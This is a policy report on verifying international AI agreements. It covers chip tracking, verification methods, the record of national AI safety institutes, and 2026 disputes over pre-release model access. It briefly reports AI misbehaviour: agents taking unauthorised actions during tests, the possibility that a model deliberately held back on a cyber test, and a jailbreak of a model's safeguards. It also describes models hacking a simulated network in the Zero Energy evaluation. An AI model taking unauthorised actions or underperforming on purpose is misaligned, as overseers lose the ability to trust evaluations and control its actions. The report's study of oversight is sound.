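Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus mostly on controlling chips already under supervision. It argues that if states lowered the compute threshold, finding hidden chips would be the first task to become infeasible. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to complete one training run at the sample threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, a site with 1,000 chips could complete one in the same time.

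Public information already shows who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, but it was looking for large sites and used public sources. Governments could add customs records and intelligence. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

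New chips are easier to track, because only a few companies make the most advanced processors, the memory they need and the machines that print them. If a register recorded chips from the factory onward, a verifier would, over time, have to search only for those sold before it began. This is a strong reason to start early, since every year of untracked sales adds chips that someone may later have to find. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, and companies or governments may object to a register for legal or commercial reasons.

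### How long the methods would take

Harack and 26 colleagues made the most detailed estimates of readiness. They reviewed research in fields such as cryptography and international relations and held informal discussions, but did not test equipment. They concluded that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, and that early research and policy work would make later verification cheaper and safer. They were much less hopeful about verifying agreements on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where secrecy and technical problems make each other worse.

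They tried not to make the problem look too easy. They assumed that developers can spread training over many sites, that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover. These are their conclusions about six kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
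|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

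The sample promise falls under the regulation of data centres, so by this estimate states could not have verified it in 2025 but could by about 2030 if they started work at once. Devices attached to existing equipment might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New security features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace the old ones. Harack and colleagues think the practical work for full-scale verification would have to begin at least a year in advance, and perhaps a few years.

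The estimate of several months looks optimistic for a system that rivals would trust. Lucid Computing has given itself 18 months to build and test a system for 16 chips. It also cites a progress review in which Amodo, a hardware engineering company, found that work on physical security and on securing the computers for reruns was behind schedule. Attack tests of the rerun method had not started.

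Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Recent AI chips offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data hidden while the chip processes it and lets outsiders confirm which program ran. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks this is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but would not rely on it to keep out the United States or China. He expects a more robust system to need a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking.

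OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried the technology in model tests, where the developer wants to protect its model and the testers want to protect their questions. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot in which staff from Britain's institute and Anthropic took part, with an open-source model as a stand-in. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial with a real Google model and confidential questions, some from Singapore's institute. A verifier could use the same approach to rerun training samples without seeing the code, although these trials only tested models.

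Human inspectors need much less preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection could also begin fairly soon. How much these measures would reveal depends on how many people know about a violation and how willing they are to talk.

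### Research that both sides can trust

An instrument designed in one country may look like a spying device to its rival, which is one reason for Americans and Chinese to work on verification together, even if each side could build good sensors alone. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, explore what such cooperation could achieve and how to do research that both countries trust. Their team of Chinese and Western researchers published the paper on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit.

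Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the sample promise, inspections would naturally count as oversight, reruns as proof, and meters or network devices as infrastructure. Combining the methods would make a weakness in one matter less, because a state that misled the inspectors would still have to produce training records that matched the power readings. Shih and colleagues caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

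Verification may also be one of the safer subjects for rivals to study together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research would spread dangerous abilities or expose secrets, and identifies verification mechanisms as a potentially suitable area.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, a nuclear precedent, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, after they had added stronger verification rules. Joint trials can evidently help to complete a stalled agreement, although these scientists had the advantage of knowing exactly which limit they had to measure.

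### What can start before a treaty

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate states. For each one, she looked for an equivalent that could monitor AI models or chips. She then considered how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want to adopt it and how soon they could.

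Krawec rated a public database of news, research papers, company statements and chip shipments as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rated voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible. She gave a low rating to a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, which the sample promise would require. Counting chips is simple, but she thinks the inventory would need a central body with the power to demand it.

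Trade could also provide inventories, as it gave the early nuclear inspectors their access. A government that controls chip exports could require buyers to report their hardware to an outside body. This requirement would not cover chips that a country keeps or makes for itself, so it would leave out much of what the United States and China want to know about each other.

| Method | State in late 2026 | What it mainly needs next |
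|---|---|---|
| Public database | Feasible now | Funding |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Feasible soon | Legal protection and access to staff |
| Visits to declared sites | Feasible now | Permission from the host |
| Power sensors | Trials on one chip and simulated data | Access to large working data centres |
| Network recorders | Detailed design | A prototype, then access |
| Confidential computing | On sale, with small trials | Better protection against powerful states |
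| New features in chips | Several years away | Cooperation from chipmakers |
| Neutral data centre | Proposed | Agreement between rival governments |
| Register of chips | Technically feasible | A duty to report |

Most of the research in this table can go ahead without a treaty, and some of it already has. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), organised by two non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. Companies could also volunteer a few servers for trials. But only governments can authorise permanent instruments in every large data centre, especially in military ones. States can search for hidden sites with their own satellites and intelligence without asking permission.

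Engineers also need to know roughly what states will promise. If states promised to do no training at a particular site, a sensor that recognised training might be enough. If they promised to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, someone would have to measure computation accurately. If the threshold were raised to 10²⁷, the 10 per cent error at the site with 100,000 chips would be much smaller than the runs inspectors were looking for.

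Amodo, which is building a pilot to rerun work from a rack of H200s, asks companies and governments in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* to say which claims matter most, because some tools are useful for only one claim. Governments could answer without promising anything. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. If officials named a few promises they might one day make, with approximate thresholds, engineers could start testing the right tools before negotiations began.

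## The record of the AI safety institutes and their network

Governments that wanted to try verification tools would probably turn first to their AI safety institutes, which already employ engineers and deal with developers. The leading institutes have become good at assessing what a model can do. Outside the European Union, though, they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

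### Mandates, money and powers

| Body | Began | Where it sits | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (United States) | 2023 | NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department | None |
| AI Office (European Union) | 2024 | European Commission | The Commission can demand information, test models and impose fines |
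| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body | None |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | 2024 | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | None |
| AI Safety Institute (Singapore) | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | None |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that had operated since April 2023, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in an OECD database. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no statute of its own, so ministers could reorganise it without asking Parliament. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

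The American centre, CAISI, does similar work with much less money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from mid-2026, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI has a little under $90 million, almost six times as much, and more than three times the staff. The difference shows in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

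Both governments have dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. When British ministers explained the change to Parliament in February 2025, they stressed national security and protecting citizens from crime, as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. The Trump administration renamed the American institute that June. Testing continued in both countries, but the security mission has brought Britain's AISI closer to the intelligence services. Transformer reports that its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and that its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Those ties give AISI influence in London, but they would also give a Chinese developer good reason not to share a model with it.

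In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported in July that the next director had resigned after three months and that the head of NIST had taken over temporarily. By November CAISI still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The administration had also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June, and other governments can't rely on a verifier if its own government decides which findings they see.

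A bill described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) would establish CAISI in law and, according to Transformer, raise its funding to $20 million. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but companies could still turn its testers away.

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives its institute a legal basis. Singapore made an existing university centre its institute, an arrangement a little like that of the Finnish chemical weapons laboratory.

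#### The European exception

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, enforcement powers over developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order changes and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

The Act also includes a limited duty to report large training runs. Stricter rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that almost all developers of such models are American. The Commission, an international authority, therefore already has a legal right to information from foreign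 AI companies because they want to sell to Europeans, much as trade gave early nuclear inspectors their access.

But the Commission enforces a law on companies, which is different from checking whether states keep their promises to each other. Military uses fall outside the Act, and a developer can largely avoid it by keeping a model out of the European market. A government that wanted to hide a training run would probably use the model for military purposes and keep it out of that market.

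### From an agreement to a published result

AISI can't order a company to give it access to a model, so a test starts with an agreement. *AI Security Institute*, a Wikipedia article, lists access agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The company usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets the testers connect to it. It may also switch off the model's safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model could help with an attack if it refuses to. The testers choose a risk, build tasks that represent it and run the model on them several times. They share their findings with the company, ideally before release, and then decide how much to publish.

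AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the later steps. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 Astra by then, so the published results came too late to affect its launch, although the company may have received earlier findings privately.

#### The network under attack

The testers used a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. An easier range had been a useful test for only a few months. It required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6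 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no password for the company's systems. The testers told it to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems and gave it no hints.

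GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, though the sample is small. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have such a streak only about one time in twenty, so the true rate under these conditions is probably higher.

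#### How far the result goes

Some of the conditions helped the attackers. No human or AI defenders were watching the network, and the testers had turned off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it worked poorly with their simulation. They also misconfigured a router, so a model could fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The successful runs therefore don't show that the models could have broken into those machines.

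AISI notes that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The test network was unusually small and simple, and it left out the cloud services that most real companies rely on. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded to the findings by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

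This is impressive evaluation work, and AISI was right to publish its own error. But it has two weaknesses as evidence for another government. The test required OpenAI's cooperation, because the testers needed a version of each model with its cyber safeguards off. Also, only one institute ran the test, whereas chemical weapons samples go to at least two laboratories.

The test would also be much better at showing that a state had broken a promise than at showing that it had kept one. Suppose a state promised that its companies would not release a model able to break into a network like Zero Energy. A single genuine break-in by the released model would show that it has the ability, at least under the test's conditions. Twelve failed attempts would be much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers might have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it might have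 deliberately held back.

### The Network's first two years

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. CSIS noted that the founding statement set no specific goals. The statement said only that cooperation "may include" activities such as coordinating research and developing tests together.

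Before the San Francisco meeting, *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI website, called for a secretariat and compared three ways to host it. The members could take turns, choose one country, or place it in an international organisation such as the UN or the OECD. One permanent host would bring continuity but might seem biased. The members have since made Britain the Network Coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. This is closest to the single-country option, though a coordinator is much less than a secretariat with its own staff.

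Britain took the role when the members adopted their current name and decided to focus on the science of measurement. The change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) said afterwards that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. That is normal for a national delegation, but it is an odd aim for a body that might one day have to judge American compliance.

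#### Joint tests

Network members have tested models together in three exercises. In late 2024, British, American and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B and found that even small differences in method could change the results. In the next exercise, institutes tested two open models in ten languages and compared an AI judge's grades with those given by people.

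The exercise published in July 2025 covered *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. It aimed to improve methods for evaluating agents rather than to rank models. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and the other participants included Australia, Canada and the European Union. They examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

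Honest testers can report different scores for the same model. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each hacking task on any attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task would expect to report a score of 20 per cent. Another that allows five attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, would expect to report about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Both figures are correct, but a state that had promised to stay below 50 per cent would quote the lower one and its rival the higher. A treaty limiting what models can do would have to specify the test in this kind of detail.

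#### The guidance of July 2026

The members of the Network (abbreviated NAAIMES) put some of these lessons into their first guidance document, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). They completed it around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, about 20 months after they first met in San Francisco.

Under the guidance, evaluators should decide why they are testing and what they want to measure before they choose a test. They should check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and that the answers were not in the models' training data. Every model should be scored the same way, but instructions and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because instructions that suit one model can make another look weaker than it is. If a computer grades the answers, people should check a representative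 sample.

This advice is sensible but covers only automated tests that already exist, and mostly tests of what a model can do. The members left out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results, as well as attempts to get around a model's safeguards and studies of how a model tends to behave or how much it helps a human user. They also excluded tests of agents, although they say many of the same practices apply. The Zero Energy test, in which agents attacked a network AISI had built for the purpose, therefore falls largely outside the only guidance the Network has agreed.

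According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members wrote their evaluation guidance for outside evaluators and based it partly on an American standards document. Their stated purpose so far has been to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. They say they intend to turn to AI agents next.

### How close are they to a verifier?

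The Group of Scientific Experts, which designed the system for detecting nuclear tests, is a useful comparison because it also began as national specialists cooperating without a treaty. In July 1978 it was two years old, about as old as the Network is now.

| What a verifier needs | The institutes in 2026 | The Network in 2026 | The seismologists in 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commitment to check | No, though the EU enforces a law on companies | No | No |
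| A right of access | Only in the EU | No | No, governments chose which stations to offer |
| Technical skill | Strong on testing models, unproven on data centres | Shared methods for simple tests | Strong, with a basic design for a worldwide system |
| Protection of secrets | Good enough for some companies, untested with rival states | Little tested | Stations shared only simple measurements |
| Acceptance by rivals | No | No | Yes |
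| Stable funding | Good in Britain, weak in the United States | Depends on its members | Depended on national laboratories |
| A procedure for disputed findings | No | No | Each government drew its own conclusions |

Technical skill is the institutes' main strength, but it is narrower than it looks. AISI can measure AI models' hacking ability as well as almost anyone outside the AI companies. Checking how much computation a developer used would take other skills, such as reading power meters, tracing chips and searching for hidden sites. None of the institutes' joint exercises has involved these skills.

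The institutes have broad access to models as long as everyone cooperates. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister saying in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Mythos and Fable before release. But companies choose what to show, and events in 2026 showed that models can also be withheld from Britain. Seismologists in one country could detect a large explosion in another, but an institute that loses access to a model cannot test it.

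Secrecy also makes it harder to convince other governments. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they reach their results but withhold dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons or ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Allies may accept a summary on trust, but a rival accused of breaking a promise would ask for the details the institute had withheld. The trials of confidential computing with the British and Singaporean institutes only begin to address this problem.

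The Network differs most from the seismologists' group in its membership. The seismologists' group included both Cold War rivals, while the Network includes most of the leading Western developers' home governments but not China, whose compliance Washington would most want to check. The Network now does little more than write testing advice for its members' companies, and China's absence matters less for that work than it would for verifying an agreement.

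The Network is ahead in one respect, because its members ran three joint exercises within about eight months of their first meeting, while the seismologists did not hold a worldwide test until their group was eight years old. Running a published test on an available model is far easier than linking seismic stations around the world. Still, the Network's speed suggests that AI testers could try out a common procedure quickly once they had agreed on one.

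The institutes have a harder task than the seismologists did, though. A one-kiloton explosion produced the same seismic waves in 1996 as in 1976, so the seismologists' work stayed useful for twenty years. AISI had to replace its hardest cyber range within months. The institutes would have to keep rebuilding their tests for as long as a limit on AI abilities lasted, and the parties would have to agree each time that the new test checked compliance with the same limit as the old one.

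They would also need to know what the promise was. France's institute, in its advice on testing with limited resources, recommends first identifying the decision the testing will inform and the result that would change it. For AISI, that decision might be whether to warn British companies about a new kind of attack. No institute has yet had to determine whether a foreign state has broken a promise, so nobody has settled how strong the evidence would have to be.

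The Network also has no public procedure for handling disagreements between institutes about a model. Its members could practise one now by having one institute repeat a sample of another's tests and publishing any differences. Or they could leave each government to judge the results for itself, as the seismologists did. But seismologists in any capital could reanalyse the same recordings, while a government that doubted the Zero Energy result would need OpenAI's permission to repeat the test.

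## Events of 2026 that tested the institutes: withheld models and competing bodies

For about six weeks in the autumn of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not count on seeing new American models before their release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. Later that month, news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had tested them. The Trump administration dropped the request in October. Meanwhile, China and the leading American companies were each setting up AI bodies, which might later help or compete with an international verifier.

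### How Britain lost early access and regained it

AISI had started the year in a strong position. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the US government was beginning to take more control over who saw such models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had updated terms.

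An executive order followed in early June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order gives the US government a "voluntary" preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them. The threshold for which models qualify is classified, so outsiders can't know when the preview applies.

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Amazon had alerted the White House to a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it cut off every customer. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply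 Mythos to some trusted American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). In July, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5.

By August, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

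#### The request in September

Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that a developer had kept from AISI before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). That week, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

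On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to let US agencies review their models first. A British official confirmed the story the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with allies. The official also justified the request "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*).

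The request reportedly covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test them, so the institute apparently missed its chance to influence those launches.

AISI avoided a public quarrel. According to Koopman, its director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that Anthropic had not supplied its newest model but said the institute had strong relations with every leading developer. The Cabinet Office also stressed that AISI was still working with Anthropic.

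It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did. But Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before Politico's story, and nobody has published the date of the request. If the policy applied to every new frontier model, it is also unclear why OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra, though perhaps American testers had already finished testing it.

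#### The reversal in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and restored Britain's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. The British government confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release. Narayan was "very confident" about access to the latest models but less sure that it would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

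AISI's December report covered GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, so AISI's work with OpenAI continued. It is less clear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

### What the gap would mean for a verifier

Defenders of the current arrangement can fairly reply that Washington restored access within weeks. It had asked for a delay, not a permanent refusal, and lobbying by a friendly government was apparently enough to end it. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described the reversal as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. AISI could still study most of the models after launch, and a delay of a few weeks does little harm to research.

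Delay matters more when testers want to influence a release. If AISI doesn't find a dangerous weakness until a month after launch, the company has lost the chance to fix it before release, and attackers may already be using it.

A verifier would face a worse problem, because it would need access most during a dispute over compliance, when the host government would be reluctant to give it. In September, the United States had not accused Britain of anything, nor had Britain accused any American company of breaking a promise. In a compliance dispute, Washington could make the same request and again say it was checking the security of its own systems. Other governments would have no good way to tell a genuine security check from an attempt to hide a violation.

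Even rare refusals add up when testing needs the consent of two parties. Suppose a company and its government each agree to outside testing for 95 per cent of new models, and decide independently. Testers would have about a 90 per cent chance of access to any one model (0.95 × 0.95), but only a 36 per cent chance of access to ten in a row. Real refusals would also cluster around the most sensitive models, which a verifier would most need to examine.

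A legal right of access would help, though it would not guarantee entry. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites despite its safeguards agreement, but Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, could at least tell the Security Council that Iran was breaking an obligation. Britain could not make that complaint when the White House and the companies withheld models, because no agreement gave AISI a right to see them.

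The June export order would also have obstructed an international inspectorate. It covered foreigners working inside the United States, so the inspectorate's non-American staff could not have used the models even in an American data centre. An agreement would have to exempt inspectors from such orders explicitly, much as the missile treaty gave Soviet officers the right to enter American bases.

#### Would more authority cost the institutes their access?

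After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the copyright campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. That would give AISI a legal right to test models, which it now lacks. But a British law could mainly reach models sold in Britain, so a company could offer its most sensitive model only to American customers.

The European Union's AI Office can demand access to models under a published law, but RUSI observes that companies are reluctant to share models with it because it is a regulator. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had limited that model to American organisations, so it probably fell outside the European rules.

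Voluntary testing also has an advantage, because a company may show a sympathetic research institute things it would keep from a regulator, including versions of a model without safeguards. AISI might therefore learn less from companies if governments gave it the power to punish them.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London think tank, expects access to shrink in any case. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start" and thinks Britain's AI strategy should not depend on AISI for more than another two years. If the United States treats its lead in AI as a security asset, as he argues, American officials may see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Making the network a verifier would strengthen that impression, unless the United States had first agreed to let it judge American conduct.

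His forecast has done poorly so far, since Washington restored access the following month. But the US government restricted foreigners' access to frontier models twice within four months, which shows that an institute can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

### Dependence on companies for staff and information

AISI depends on the companies for staff as well as models. It has recruited people from OpenAI and Google because few others know how to test such systems. Apart from senior leaders, its employees earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Some described their time in government as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

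AISI's testers may have to assess a former employer or a future one, and staff who hope to return to a company may hesitate to embarrass it. The missile inspectors of 1988 also came from the armed forces whose weapons the treaty covered, but they inspected the other side's bases.

No public evidence shows that such ties have weakened AISI's findings. It found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and in August it reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during tests. AISI has also dealt with at least one obvious conflict of interest. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. By May 2026 Anthropic was approaching a valuation of $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023.

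A more definite obstacle is that AISI's researchers do not receive details of how companies train their leading models. They can do good work on the risks of hacking or biological weapons without these details, but they would need them to check compliance with a limit on training.

Companies and governments also lack a shared definition of sufficient access. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. One company might give testers a week with the public version of its model, another might give them a month with the safeguards off, and both could say they had allowed outside testing. If a treaty used equally vague words, the parties would have to settle the definition during their first dispute.

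### China outside the Network

No Chinese institution belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, though The Star includes China among the countries that have formed institutes like AISI. China's version, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state-linked research institutes. It mainly represents Chinese expertise abroad, while its members do their own research and testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has assessed whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

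The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the legal power over companies that AISI lacks. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. They must also explain their training data and algorithms when regulators ask. These assessments focus heavily on political content and other prohibited material, so they serve a different purpose from most of AISI's tests. Foreign governments also can't readily check the results.

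China's exclusion has a practical justification. Joint tests of dangerous abilities can reveal how to make a model more dangerous, and American officials would probably share less in a network that included China. A smaller group can also agree on methods faster. These are good reasons to keep some work among allies, especially tests involving biological weapons or ways to defeat safeguards.

But a verifier would have to convince Beijing, and Chinese experts have not taken part in the Network's joint exercises. They have therefore had no chance to object to a test before it becomes established, or to see for themselves that the other testers report honestly. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades building that kind of familiarity between Cold War rivals. AI institutes could start with a harmless subject, such as how to score ordinary tests of open models.

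Open models would suit this purpose because nobody needs a rival government's permission to examine them. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. British, American and Chinese testers can all run these models on their own computers. Leading American companies keep most of their best models closed, so Chinese institutes have far less opportunity to check Western claims about them. A verification scheme based only on access that companies already give would therefore be lopsided, even if neither side had secret models.

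### The Chinese-led world organisation

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in the city. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation, keep AI development beneficial and safe, and spread the benefits more fairly. The Chinese foreign ministry had earlier presented the proposal as a response to developing countries' wishes.

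Those aims include neither inspections nor limits on AI development, so the July agreement is not a binding agreement on AI in the sense used here. States usually also have to ratify an agreement like this after signing it, and it is unclear how far ratification has progressed. For now, the new organisation is best seen as a possible proto-agency with members but no known verification powers.

The Shanghai organisation might still gain such a role later. The International Atomic Energy Agency also attracted members by promoting a new technology, long before most of them accepted full inspections. The Shanghai organisation could attract members by offering training, computing power or help with AI models, and later make safety checks a condition for some of that help.

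The comparison with the nuclear agency is weak because the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to that agency from the beginning, and its headquarters were in neutral Austria. The United States is unlikely to let inspectors from a Chinese-led organisation into its data centres, and China is unlikely to let the Network's inspectors into its own.

### The companies' own standards body

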